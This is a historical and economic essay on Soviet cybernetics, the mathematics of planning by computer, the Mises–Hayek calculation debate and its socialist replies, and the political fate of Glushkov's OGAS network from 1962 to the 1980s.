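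The analysts had good reasons to investigate the Soviet plans and to expect an attempt to build a network. The Soviet Union had surprised the United States with Sputnik in 1957, and the analysts were right that the Soviet government had ordered a design for a network. They could not visit Soviet ministries to count the computers, but they had some secret sources, which they listed separately from the published newspapers and journals. None of this supported a forecast that the attempt would succeed within a few years, because success depended on machines and on the cooperation of ministries, and the analysts had little evidence of either.

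Others who followed the same literature were more careful. Levien and Maron (1964), in *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union*, surveyed the subject for officials and soldiers and said it had become one of "intense interest" there, which publications could establish. A year after Schlesinger's date, Holland (1971), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 1, No. 3*, reported that a Party congress had ordered major national efforts in computing. The same issue described a lack of progress on the State Network of Computer Centres.

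### The effect on American research

From 1963 the Information Processing Techniques Office, part of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), generously funded computing research, including artificial intelligence, at MIT and elsewhere. "It was heaven," recalled the MIT scientist Marvin Minsky, who remembered having more money than he could spend. In the late 1960s the same office began work on ARPANET, the network that later grew into the Internet. Gerovitch suggests that the cybernetics scare helped by drawing the attention of American science administrators to the relationship between people and machines.

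His best evidence is the personal connections of the office's head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider had attended Wiener's weekly discussions and worked closely with Miller and Rosenblith, who later joined Wiesner's panel. He also divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's White House staff, where he led a panel on scientific communications. So he very probably knew about the scare.

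It is harder to show that the scare led to any spending. Licklider had described a network of "thinking centers" in 1960, two years before Ford's talk, and he told Pentagon officials that computers people could work with directly would solve their military command problems. Gerovitch cites no budget request or memo in which anyone at ARPA gave Soviet cybernetics as a reason for spending. If anything, the panel's advice pointed the other way. Such a memo would strengthen the case considerably, but for now the evidence is the timing and the fact that the people involved knew each other.

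Gerovitch also argues that the scare made the word "cybernetics" suspect in the United States and the field harder to fund. Heinz von Foerster, a leading cyberneticist, remembered that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could", though he said they neglected the field rather than suppressed it. Here too the scare is only one possible cause, since the FBI had already put Wiener under surveillance for refusing to support military work after Hiroshima.

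ARPANET's builders at first wanted only to let research groups share one another's computers. Gerovitch thinks this modest aim may explain why they succeeded and the Soviet designers, who wanted to regulate an entire economy, did not. This is plausible, though the Americans also started with ample money and research groups that already had computers worth connecting.

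## What a planning computer would have had to calculate

When Aksel Berg promised "continuous optimal planning" in 1962, he conflated two calculations that differ greatly in difficulty. One finds a balanced plan, in which the mines dig enough coal for the steelworks and the steelworks make enough steel for the mines. The other finds the optimal plan, the best of the balanced plans. Both require a description of the whole economy, and much of the argument about planning by computer has been over whether anyone could supply it.

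### Balancing coal and steel

The figures for an imaginary economy with two products can be arranged in rows and columns to form an input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief made a standard tool.

| | To make 1 tonne of coal | To make 1 tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Coal used up | 0.2 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes |
| Steel used up | 0.4 tonnes | 0.1 tonnes |

Households want 100 tonnes of coal and 40 tonnes of steel, which economists call final demand. The planners cannot simply order those amounts. To produce them, the two industries would use up 32 tonnes of coal and 44 tonnes of steel, which is more steel than they would have made. Total output has to cover what industry uses as well as what households want:

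coal = 0.2 × coal + 0.3 × steel + 100

steel = 0.4 × coal + 0.1 × steel + 40

The solution is 170 tonnes of coal and 120 tonnes of steel. Industry uses 70 tonnes of the coal and 80 tonnes of the steel, which leaves exactly 100 tonnes of coal and 40 tonnes of steel.

For any number of products, economists write this as x = Ax + d, where x is the list of total outputs, A is the table and d is final demand. Moving Ax to the other side gives (I − A)x = d, where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d. For coal and steel, a planner can read from the inverse (I − A)⁻¹ that each extra tonne of coal for households takes 1.5 tonnes of coal and 0.67 tonnes of steel in total, and each extra tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal and 1.33 tonnes of steel. With those four numbers, the planner can work out the outputs needed to meet any new demand by multiplying and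 adding.

Some tables have no solution. If a tonne of steel needed 1.8 tonnes of coal, the two industries would use up everything they made, however much they produced, and leave nothing for households.

Now suppose the manager of the steelworks reports that a tonne of steel takes 0.36 tonnes of coal when it really takes 0.3. Kushnirsky described the good reasons Soviet managers had for such misreporting. The computer returns a plan of 181.25 tonnes of coal and 125 tonnes of steel. The planners send the steelworks 45 tonnes of coal, the works burns 37.5, and the manager keeps 7.5 in reserve. The plan still balances, so the calculation can't reveal the false figure, and a faster computer would produce the same wrong plan.

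The lie does more harm if the mines are already producing their maximum of 170 tonnes. The planners then believe only 92.8 tonnes of coal remain for households, so households go short while 7.2 tonnes sit in the steelworks' yard.

### Choosing the best plan

Balancing gives the planner no choices, because the table allows only one way of making each product. There are therefore as many equations as unknowns and, if the economy can run at all, one answer. In practice, a factory can often make the same part on several machines, and a country can generate electricity from coal, oil or rivers. Linear programming is a mathematical method for choosing among such alternatives. It finds the largest or smallest possible value of a total, subject to limits, when each quantity counts toward the total and the limits in proportion to its size.

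The Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich came to it in the late 1930s, when engineers from the Plywood Trust asked how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines. He illustrated his method with a simpler case in a 1939 booklet, which appeared in English as Kantorovich's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960). A workshop makes an item from two parts, and its machines differ in what they do well:

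| Machine | Number | First parts a day, each | Second parts a day, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Turret lathe | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Automatic turret lathe | 1 | 30 | 80 |

If every type of machine makes both parts in equal numbers, the workshop finishes 77 items a day. Kantorovich instead put the turret lathes entirely on first parts and the automatic lathe entirely on second parts, and split the milling machines' time between the two so that the totals matched. The workshop then finishes 86 items a day, 11 per cent more, with no new equipment.

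In the general problem, the planner chooses what fraction of the day each machine spends on each part. The aim is to make as many of each part as possible, in equal numbers. No fraction can be negative, and each machine's fractions must add up to one. Kantorovich estimated that the usual methods of calculus would require solving tens of thousands or even millions of systems of equations. His own method was far shorter. Van de Panne and Rahnama's *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* shows that it amounts to a version of the simplex method, the procedure that became standard in the West.

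The method also produces prices. In the best plan the milling machines make some of each part, which makes sense only if both parts are equally worthwhile on those machines. A milling machine can make 10 first parts or 20 second parts in a day, so a first part must be worth two second parts. A foreman who knows only that ratio can choose the right job for both types of lathe. A day on a turret lathe is worth 40 second parts if he makes first parts and 30 if he makes second parts, so he makes first parts. On the automatic lathe the figures are 60 and 80, so he makes second parts. The planners then need to tell him only how to divide the milling machines' time.

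These are now called shadow prices, and machines have them too. A day on a milling machine is worth 6.7 finished items and a day on a turret lathe 13.3, and one more machine of either type would raise daily output by that amount. A ministry could use these prices to decide where to send a spare machine. But the prices hold only for fairly small changes. A day on the automatic lathe is worth 26.7 items, yet a second automatic lathe would add only about 22, because the workshop would begin to run short of first parts.

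*Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (Boldyrev, 2024) quotes the economist John Hicks, who concluded in 1960 that something like a price system is inherent in any problem of maximising within limits. This was awkward in the Soviet Union, where official economics held that value came from labour. Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan to suggest reforming the prices used in planning, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary, according to Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990). Kantorovich argued that his problems arose mostly under Soviet planning and not under capitalism, which Boldyrev thinks he did partly to win over policymakers. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize with Kantorovich, thought the methods applied to any economic system.

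Gardner also retells a story about the Egorov railway-carriage works in Leningrad, which used Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. The region's steel plants had been counting on that scrap, and the Party summoned Kantorovich to answer for sabotaging the economy. The military, which needed him for its atomic programme, rescued him. The works had calculated the best way to cut its own metal without accounting for the steel plants' need for scrap. Finding a national optimum would have meant including the carriage works, the steel plants and everyone they dealt with in one very large calculation.

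### How long the sums take

The method taught in school for solving a set of equations uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others, and repeats this until one unknown is left. For n products it takes about 2n³/3 operations, so ten times as many products require about a thousand times as many operations. The table shows how long the arithmetic alone takes at 20,000 operations a second, a good speed for a computer around 1960, and at 100 billion, which an ordinary desktop processor can now reach.

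| Products | Entries in the table | At 20,000 operations a second | At 100 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | About 25,000 | 2 minutes | Far less than a second |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 9 hours | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | About 1,000 years | Just under 2 hours |
| 10 million | 100 trillion | About 1 billion years | About 200 years |

The smallest case is the first Soviet input-output table, from 1960, which covered 157 products. Estimates of the real number of products ran to 10 or 12 million, so each row stood for more than 60,000 on average. Cottrell and Cockshott, in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), judge that the table was of little practical use. A good machine could have solved it in a couple of minutes, so speed was hardly the obstacle for the one table the planners had. A more detailed table would have been slow to solve, and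 someone would also have had to collect its entries.

Planners can avoid most of the work by guessing and correcting. They start the coal and steel plan with final demand alone, 100 and 40. They then add to final demand what industry needs to produce those amounts, and the plan becomes 132 and 84. Repeating this step with each new plan gives 151.6 and 101.2, then 160.7 and 110.8. The gap between the planned coal and the right answer of 170 roughly halves each round, and after twenty rounds it is less than a ten-thousandth of a tonne. Each round takes only one pass through the table. Most entries in a detailed table are zero, since a shoe factory, for example, buys no turbines, and a program can skip those entries.

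The economist Cottrell and the computer scientist Cockshott calculated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would take to plan 10 million products. Solving the equations directly would take 1.5 million years, and repeatedly correcting an estimate would take about 3 years. If each product needs 100 inputs on average and the program skips the inputs a product doesn't use, the time falls to 17 minutes. Samothrakis's *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) reports actual runs, with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, each needing as many as 2,000 others. A single desktop processor solved every case in under 20 seconds. The data were invented, which matters little for a test of speed.

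The old claims of impossibility no longer hold for a balanced plan. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* cites a Soviet economist's estimate that the whole population of the world would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan. Cottrell and Cockshott's 17-minute calculation produces only a balanced plan, and finding the best plan is harder. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated that optimising a Soviet-sized economy by linear programming would take roughly a thousand years on a desktop machine in 2012, a figure repeated in P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*. A data centre has many thousands of times the power of a desktop, so the optimal plan may now be within reach too, if programmers can divide the work efficiently.

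### Mises and Hayek on the missing knowledge

The best-known objection to planning is older than the electronic computer. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners would be "groping in the dark" because they could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. To decide whether a new railway should go through a hill, which takes more labour and explosives, or around it, which takes more steel, planners have to compare hours of digging with tonnes of steel.

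Mises considered several ways to weigh one use of resources against another, as Cottrell and Cockshott recount before trying to refute him. A farmer can weigh pasture against hunting in his head, but no single mind can do this for an industrial economy. He argued that counting hours of labour leaves out natural resources and treats all work as alike. Market prices work well, but if the state owns every mine and steelworks, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. Mises allowed that consumer goods could still have prices under socialism.

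Kantorovich's shadow prices partly answer this, since they are prices for machines that nobody has sold. According to Boldyrev, Kantorovich regarded their discovery as his main contribution to economics. But he calculated them from a table of what each machine could do and a decision that the workshop should make equal numbers of both parts. A planning office would need such a table for every workshop in the country, and someone would have to decide in what proportions to make everything people consume. According to Gardner, Kantorovich's followers never found a way to deal with the information problems of Soviet planning.

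Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger ally, built his case on those facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if planners already had all the data. Society faces a different problem, he wrote, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among people who each know the "particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living from tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route, that would otherwise sail empty or half full. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but would struggle to write it down. A furnace worker, for example, may know from the colour of the metal when to pour but be unable to describe that judgement on a form.

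Later followers take the argument further. Don Lavoie, whose history of the debate appeared in 1985, held that planners could not set up the equations in the first place, however many they could solve, because some of the data do not exist until people compete and trade. Nobody knows whether a steelworks could manage on 0.25 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel until somebody tries, and under competition a firm that succeeds can undercut the others. Lavoie regretted that Hayek had mentioned the difficulty of solving thousands of equations, because it suggested that better computers might settle the matter.

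*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restates Mises's problem of economic calculation as the formal question of whether, given an economy and a policy objective, any allocation of resources achieves that objective. Its companion is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check guarantees that the theorems follow from the axioms, but historians and economists would have to judge whether an actual planning office fits those axioms.

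### The socialist replies

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could do without real markets for machines and materials. A planning board would set their prices. Managers would choose the cheapest combination of inputs at those prices and produce up to the point where the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything left over, and repeat this until supply matched demand. In 1967 Lange described the market as a computing device "of the pre-electronic age" and thought even the board's trial and error unnecessary, because a computer could solve the equations directly.

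Lange's scheme shows that prices do not have to come from private owners, but it relies on managers, because only they know what the last unit cost to make and the board has no independent way to check. Hayek also doubted that a board could change its prices as fast as conditions changed. Cottrell and Cockshott, though socialists, add that factories would meanwhile be working to mismatched plans, and that the resulting shortages could spread. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a recent defence of Hayek, argues that Lange misread him by treating the problem as one of collecting scattered facts quickly enough.

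Cottrell and Cockshott instead proposed labour time as the unit of account, with a procedure that uses shoppers' choices to decide how much labour to devote to each consumer good. The hours can be calculated from the same input-output table. Suppose a tonne of coal and a tonne of steel each take 3 hours of direct work. Including the labour needed to make the coal and steel used up in production brings the totals to 6.5 hours for a tonne of coal and 5.5 for a tonne of steel. Planners can compare these totals with the hours in any other product.

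They suggested that collecting the data would require cheap personal computers in every enterprise, each running a spreadsheet of the enterprise's production conditions, with a national Teletext system and universal product codes to link them. To answer the point about discovery, they proposed an "innovation budget" from which two or more separate agencies would pay for experiments, so that an inventor refused by one could try another. They concede that earlier critics who called labour accounting impracticable were probably right at the time. In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), they argue that the Soviet collapse discredits one form of planning but need not rule out others.

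This refutes the claim that the calculations would take too long. It does much less to stop the manager of the steelworks from reporting an inflated 0.36, which he can type into a spreadsheet as easily as he can write it on a form. If he does, the apparent labour cost of steel rises from 5.5 hours to about 6, and everybody who uses steel bases their decisions on the wrong figure. The innovation budget might uncover better methods, but the agencies would still have to judge which experiments had worked, relying partly on the people who ran them.

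Samothrakis is more candid than most advocates on this point and accepts that the objection about knowledge is "still very valid". He therefore confines his scheme to basic goods such as food, shelter and electricity, for which most people's needs are alike and change slowly, and leaves the rest to the market. Demand for bread is fairly easy to forecast, but he would get the production figures by asking managers how much of each input they need, and he assumes that it is in everybody's interest to cooperate.

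### Recent simulations and models

Simulations let researchers run a planner and a market side by side, which has rarely happened in history. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a computerised planner scored better than two versions of a market in all fifteen invented economies. The score combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution, so lower scores were better. In the first ten economies, the planner averaged 0.10 and the better of the two markets averaged 0.27.

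Its author, Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero, explains why this does not show that planning is better. The planner received the true input-output table and had to estimate only demand, with an average error of about 3 per cent. The comparison therefore assumed an answer to Hayek's question that favoured the planner. The market had 140 firms assigned at random to 150 sectors. Typically, 61 sectors had no firm, and no firm could move into them, however high the price rose.

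The same simulation includes a test of lying. Participants exaggerated their needs by between 15 and 140 per cent, an audit caught 91 per cent of them, and on average they ended up worse off than if they had been honest. But because all of them lied at once, their exaggerations largely cancelled out and few could gain much. The steelworks, by contrast, overstates its needs by 20 per cent, below the 24 per cent at which the audit penalty begins. By the simulation's formula, a participant with average needs who was the only one to exaggerate by that much, and who faced an accurate audit, would end up about 18 per cent better off.

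Game theory offers mathematical tools for this kind of problem. It studies people who pursue their own interests against one another, and Leningrad had a strong school of it by the mid-1960s. But official Soviet economics, as Boldyrev explains, would never endorse models of conflict between self-interested agents, so attempts to apply game theory to planning remained few and inconclusive.

The newest version of the argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI). *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, models a company with a headquarters and two local managers. If only the managers can hold local knowledge, the company does better when they own the shops and ovens, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their customers like. If AI can turn that knowledge into data that headquarters can own, central ownership can be better, provided the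 gains from coordination are large enough. In the simplest case, if managers working alone could achieve half of what they achieve with headquarters, central ownership is sure to be better once joint direction multiplies the return on effort by more than 2.5.

Their examples include the American retailer Walmart, which from 1987 linked its stores to head office by satellite and decided centrally what each store would stock. This is evidence that a centre can use some of the knowledge Hayek thought it could never obtain. It is weaker evidence about a planned economy, because Walmart buys and sells at prices that its suppliers, customers and competitors help to set. The model also leaves out managers who falsify the knowledge that headquarters acquires. In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that AI could instead decentralise decisions, since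 a café owner could use it to do the forecasting and stock control that once required a head office. He also doubts that a model of the firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

Measurement may help more than calculation. A meter on the coal conveyor would show that a steelworks reporting 0.36 had burned only 0.3, and planners could then correct their table without relying on reported figures. But if a steelworks really burned 0.36 because nobody there had tried to use less, the meter would not reveal the waste.

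## OGAS and the contest over who would run it

A meter on a coal conveyor helps planners only if its readings reach them and nobody can withhold them on the way. In 1962 the Soviet government asked the mathematician Viktor Glushkov to design a computer network that could carry such information from the whole economy. For the next eight years the agencies that would have to share the network argued over who should run it. In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, accepted a network of computing centres but rejected the economic models and the powerful new agency that Glushkov wanted with it.

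Glushkov was known for his work in algebra before he took over a computing laboratory in Kiev in 1956 and built it into the Institute of Cybernetics. He is the main witness to these negotiations. In January 1982, in hospital and dying of a brain tumour, he dictated his memories to his daughter over nine days, and his colleague Malinovsky published much of what he told her in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. Glushkov was an interested party recalling meetings from up to twenty years earlier, and some of his dates are wrong. Reports by American analysts who followed the Soviet press at the time, and Safronov's research in Gosplan's files, provide a partial check on his account.

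### What Glushkov proposed

Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, took Glushkov to see Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy head of the government, in November 1962. Kosygin liked the idea, and the government set up a commission and appointed Glushkov to chair it. As chair, he could visit any minister, or sit in a corner and watch how officials made decisions. He spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration following its paperwork, spent rather longer at Gosplan, and visited at least 100 factories, mines and farms in 1963.

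The economist Vasily Nemchinov and his students proposed a simpler scheme, in which the state would open large computing centres in Moscow, Kiev and a few other cities. Economists would bring their problems to a centre, have them calculated and take the answers home. Glushkov wanted people to use the computers remotely. He thought Nemchinov's scheme was already out of date, because his own institute in Kiev had processed measurements sent from a research ship in the Atlantic.

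His design put between 100 and 200 large centres in the main industrial cities, under a national centre in Moscow. Fast lines would connect them, so that an operator could copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto a tape in Moscow. Below the large centres, some 20,000 smaller ones would serve ministries and enterprises. Factories would send their figures to the nearest centre, and the network would store them in data banks that an authorised person could consult from anywhere after an automatic identity check.

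That last feature caused much of the trouble. Gosplan had always depended on the information ministries passed on, but under Glushkov's design one of its officials could have looked up a factory's steel stocks without asking the ministry. Mamali (2017), reviewing Peters's book, notes that Glushkov conceived OGAS as the nation's nervous system. But ministries, unlike nerves, had several reasons to withhold information.

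OGAS would have used mathematical models to turn incoming figures into plans and management decisions. Glushkov also proposed electronic money, which Malinovsky lists among several ideas for running the state better, along with a system to prevent graft. Electronic money might also have helped planners check for false reports, since a record of what a steelworks had paid for coal would have given them a figure that did not come from its manager. Keldysh approved everything in the design except electronic money, which he thought would only stir up controversy, and he advised Glushkov to keep it separate. Glushkov wrote to the Central Committee about it instead, and officials discussed the letter several times but never reached a decision.

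Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over three five-year plans. He expected the first plan to cost 5 billion and return slightly more, and the total gains to reach at least 100 billion by the end of the third. Some later accounts give the cost as 100 billion roubles, with a fivefold return. They have probably mistaken the projected gains for the cost, because 100 billion is five times 20 billion.

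The first stage was a fair test, because Kosygin could have stopped after five years if the government had not recovered the 5 billion. But nearly all the promised gain was due in the second and third plans, and nobody could check it beforehand. According to Malinovsky, Glushkov also calculated that the completed system would at least double the size of the economy, but neither man explains how. Glushkov did warn Kosygin that the project would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He gave these estimates to the head of the government in secret, so they were not an overpromise in the sense used earlier, even if they were wrong.

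Andrei Kirilenko, a secretary of the Central Committee, was not impressed by Glushkov's numbers. He told Glushkov that when he made a speech at a factory, its efficiency went up by 5 per cent, which was much better than "your two percent".

### The agency that objected gets the project

Before ministers saw the design, the government's commission struck out the entire economic part, including the models, and left only the network. Officials burned the secret pages, and Glushkov's institute could not keep a copy, so historians cannot say exactly what the 1964 version would have calculated or whom it would have instructed.

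Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, was among the firmest opponents. He said that his agency had been founded on Lenin's initiative and was coping with its work quite well. Glushkov dismissed this as demagogy. Starovsky's opposition is understandable, though, because the government got its figures from his agency, and under the new design officials could have gone straight to the data. He persuaded Kosygin that the existing statistics were good enough for running the state.

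Glushkov submitted the project in June 1964 and presented it to the leading ministers in November, a month after Kosygin became head of the government. He mentioned Starovsky's objections, as he had to. The ministers then gave the project to Starovsky's agency to rework, with help from the Ministry of the Radio Industry.

The agency based its estimate of the computing power it needed on the paperwork it already handled. Its regional offices in Arkhangelsk, in the far north, and Nukus, in Central Asia, counted the documents, statistical reports and letters they received. The designers estimated that each digit or letter took 50 operations on a mechanical calculator and ten times as many on an electronic computer, and concluded that a computer in either place would need to perform 2,000 operations a second. That is four characters a second, about the speed of an ordinary typist. Ordinary Soviet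 computers of the 1960s ran at least twice as fast as the designers required. Glushkov thought the result ridiculous, but it was a reasonable estimate of what it would take to mechanise the existing reports. It did not cover a system meant to collect different information and use it to plan.

A second commission, which Glushkov had declined to chair on ethical grounds, then rejected the agency's version. He recalled its members telling him that they did not share all his ideas, but his project at least contained planning, while Starovsky's contained only statistics. He proposed that the commission rate the work unsatisfactory but still move on to technical design under the Academy, Gosplan and the radio ministry. The others refused, and by his account the government told Gosplan to start again.

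Glushkov's dates conflict with Soviet press reports. He recalled Gosplan taking over by about 1966 and achieving nothing by 1968. According to McDonald and Holland (1969) in *Soviet Cybernetics*, however, a joint resolution of the Party and the government in April 1966 gave the Central Statistical Administration primary responsibility for the network. The same issue carries an article dated February 1969 by A. Ya. Boyarsky, who directed the agency's research institute. He reported that work on refining the preliminary design had finished in 1968 and that work on the hardware would continue in 1969. Either two agencies were designing one network at the same time, or Glushkov merged events from several years in his memory. The printed resolution is the better evidence for the date.

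Gosplan wanted the job. Its computing centre used a British Elliott 503 to calculate how an industry should expand and to forecast what people would buy in 1968–70. McDonald and Holland noted that some supporters of the network doubted the Central Statistical Administration's competence and would have preferred Gosplan to build it. *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), later written by a contractor for the CIA, found that other users regarded both agencies' interests as too narrow. A ministry that did not want the Central Statistical Administration reading its files had little reason to prefer Gosplan, which set its targets.

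### What RAND expected in March 1969

Holland's commentary on Boyarsky's article is perhaps the most useful contemporary document on the dispute, because he wrote it before the Politburo had decided anything. He expected the government to scrap the single territorial network and let each ministry or agency build its own. He thought the pressure to do this was political at first, and began when officials saw what it would mean for "an outside, independent computer agency" to control their information. More recently, computer specialists had also begun to doubt that anybody could build such a large single system with the technology of the day.

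He had reason to take the specialists seriously. The first stage was to use Ural-11, Ural-14 and Ural-16 computers in the regional centres. The Ural-11 and Ural-14 were not performing as well as the designers had hoped, and nobody in the West had seen any sign of the Ural-16. Sources also differed considerably on the network's planned size.

| Design | Larger centres | Smaller centres |
|---|---|---|
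| Nemchinov's scheme, early 1960s | One in each of several big cities, with no links between them | None |
| Glushkov's draft, 1964 | 100 to 200 | 20,000 |
| First stage under the Central Statistical Administration, late 1960s | 30 regional | 500 urban |
| Later Soviet estimate in the CIA study | 200 territorial | 2,500 run by branches of industry, and 22,000 others |

Glushkov's insider recollections support Holland's forecast. He said Gosplan produced a decree rather than a design, and that it went back to management by branch of industry. Each ministry would create its own system, and these would somehow merge into a national one. He compared the result to a soup of odds and ends. "Everyone breathed a sigh of relief", he said, because no agency had to give anything up.

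The timing suited the ministries. The economic reform that accompanied their return in 1965 gave profit a larger role in judging enterprises. Liberal economists, including Evsei Liberman, had promoted such changes and opposed Glushkov's project. By Glushkov's account, they told Kosygin that their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree. Some may also have disliked the network on principle, because they wanted to free managers from the detailed orders that Glushkov wanted to improve through calculation.

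### The Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970

The project was revived towards the end of the 1960s because Soviet leaders learned that the United States was planning several computer networks, including ARPANET, which was due to begin operating in 1969. One reviewer of Peters's book suggests that ARPANET finished off the Soviet network, which seemed rigid by comparison, but Glushkov remembered the American plans renewing interest in it. He wrote to Kirilenko that it was time to return to his ideas, and begged him not to set up a commission. Kirilenko set one up anyway, under Vladimir Kirillin, with Glushkov as his deputy.

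Soviet officials gave foreign examples so much weight that Glushkov once arranged one himself. According to *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, in the 1970s Gosplan rejected his idea of selling computers and programs together as packages for particular uses, saying the Americans had no such concept. While in Finland, he persuaded a representative of a Swedish computer firm to adopt his term for these packages. He then sent the Swedish leaflets to Gosplan, whose staff hurried to catch up with Sweden.

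This time Glushkov's commission spent less effort on the design and more on who would carry it out. Sergei Korolev's rocket programme and Igor Kurchatov's atomic bomb programme had each had a Politburo member to whom the designers could take their problems, but computing had none. Glushkov therefore asked for a new State Committee for the Improvement of Management, supported by 10 to 15 research institutes. Kitov had asked Khrushchev for a similar body in 1959. Every member of the commission agreed to Glushkov's proposal except Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister.

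Peters opens his book with the meeting that followed, held on 1 October 1970 in Stalin's former office in the Kremlin. Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* reproduces the passage. The two most powerful men in the country were away. Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin was in Cairo for the funeral of President Nasser of Egypt. Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist, chaired the meeting.

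Kirillin and Glushkov spoke and answered questions. Garbuzov then described a visit to a poultry farm near Minsk, where the women tending the hens had a computer. It switched on music when a hen laid an egg and switched the lights on and off, and egg production had gone up. He proposed automating all the country's poultry farms first and thinking about a nationwide system afterwards. Glushkov laughed, and Garbuzov told him off. Garbuzov's argument was better than it sounded, because the computer did one small job with results anybody could count. A cautious finance minister could reasonably ask for more of that before he found 20 billion roubles for a system that nobody had tried.

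The meeting adopted a counterproposal that replaced the proposed state committee with a department inside the existing State Committee on Science and Technology. The government would build a network of computing centres, but the economic models were dropped for the second time. Suslov said that they might be making a mistake by not accepting the whole project, but that such a revolutionary change would be hard to carry out at present. Glushkov replied that the economy would be in such trouble by the second half of the 1970s that they would have to return to the question.

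In November Kirilenko told Glushkov that he was to be Kirillin's first deputy, and that Brezhnev had already agreed. Glushkov refused. He told Kirilenko that nobody could build even a simple rocket from that position, let alone a new way of running the economy, and that both of them would look guilty when nothing happened. Kirilenko pressed him for an hour, sometimes politely and sometimes not. The post went to Kirilenko's friend Dmitri Zhimerin, and Glushkov settled for supervising the main institute's research.

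About two years later Glushkov heard another explanation for his defeat. According to this account, Garbuzov had turned Kosygin against the new state committee by warning him that the Central Committee would use it to check up on him and his ministers. The story is second-hand and suits Glushkov, since it attributes the refusal to intrigue, but it is plausible. Party officials and government ministers both managed the economy, and a body with access to all the economic figures would have strengthened whichever group it answered to.

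### Refused or approved?

Many accounts say the Soviet leadership refused OGAS in 1970, but the 1987 CIA study describes the "approval of the OGAS conception" by the Party's Twenty-Fourth Congress in spring 1971. Both are right, but about different parts of the project.

| Part of the project | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A network of computing centres | The Politburo accepted it in October 1970 |
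| Mathematical models for running the economy | The commission removed them in 1964 and the Politburo again in 1970 |
| A state committee with authority over the agencies | The Politburo substituted a department of an existing committee |
| Electronic money | Nobody took a decision |
| The name OGAS and the long-term aim | The Party Congress adopted them in 1971 |

Six months after the Politburo cut the project's substance in October 1970, the Congress endorsed it in name. The title, as the CIA study translates it, describes a system for collecting and processing information "for accounting, planning and management" of the economy. Such a system gives planners figures but leaves the planning to them, which is roughly what remained of the project after the Politburo's decision. *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) calls the project partially rejected, which is a fair summary.

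Outsiders could easily miss the difference because the Congress, unlike the Politburo, published its documents. Glushkov says the network project stayed secret until 1977, so for six years the public knew the system's name but not its design. The CIA study, written by a contractor, had to rely on published work, which made the Congress look like the decisive event.

Publicity also brought criticism. The journalist Victor Zorza wrote in the *Washington Post* that Glushkov wanted to replace the Kremlin's leaders with computers, and an article in Britain's *Guardian* described the network as a way for the KGB to spy on people's thoughts. Glushkov suspected that the CIA was spreading disinformation to hold back the Soviet economy. He offered no evidence, and the agency had been praising Soviet cybernetics in its own reports for years. Soviet economists returning from the United States reported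 that computers were a fashion there. Glushkov responded by asking the science attaché at the Soviet embassy in Washington to describe how Americans actually used computers, because every member of the Politburo read the ambassador's reports.

### What remained

Before the Twenty-Fifth Congress in 1976, somebody tried to delete the word OGAS from the draft resolution. Glushkov saved it by proposing that the ministries build their own systems first and that the government unite them later under OGAS. The Party accepted this plan, which was very close to the arrangement he had compared to soup and to what Holland had predicted in 1969. Before the next congress, in 1981, Glushkov lobbied almost every member of the group that wrote Brezhnev's speech. On 13 December 1981 *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, published his article on OGAS under the headline "For the Whole Country". In January an assistant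 to the defence minister came to the intensive care unit to ask if the minister could help, and Glushkov told him to ask for a tank. He died on 30 January 1982.

The network was never built as a single system. A state programme for it continued under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, though Glushkov said his own institute did most of the work. Ministries had built many management systems of their own, but the CIA study found in 1987 that relatively few enterprise computers were directly connected to any ministry or regional network. In the mid-1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government finally created a State Committee for Computing and Informatics to coordinate the computer programme. The contractor thought the committee's success would depend on how it fared against the bureaucracies of several dozen ministries.

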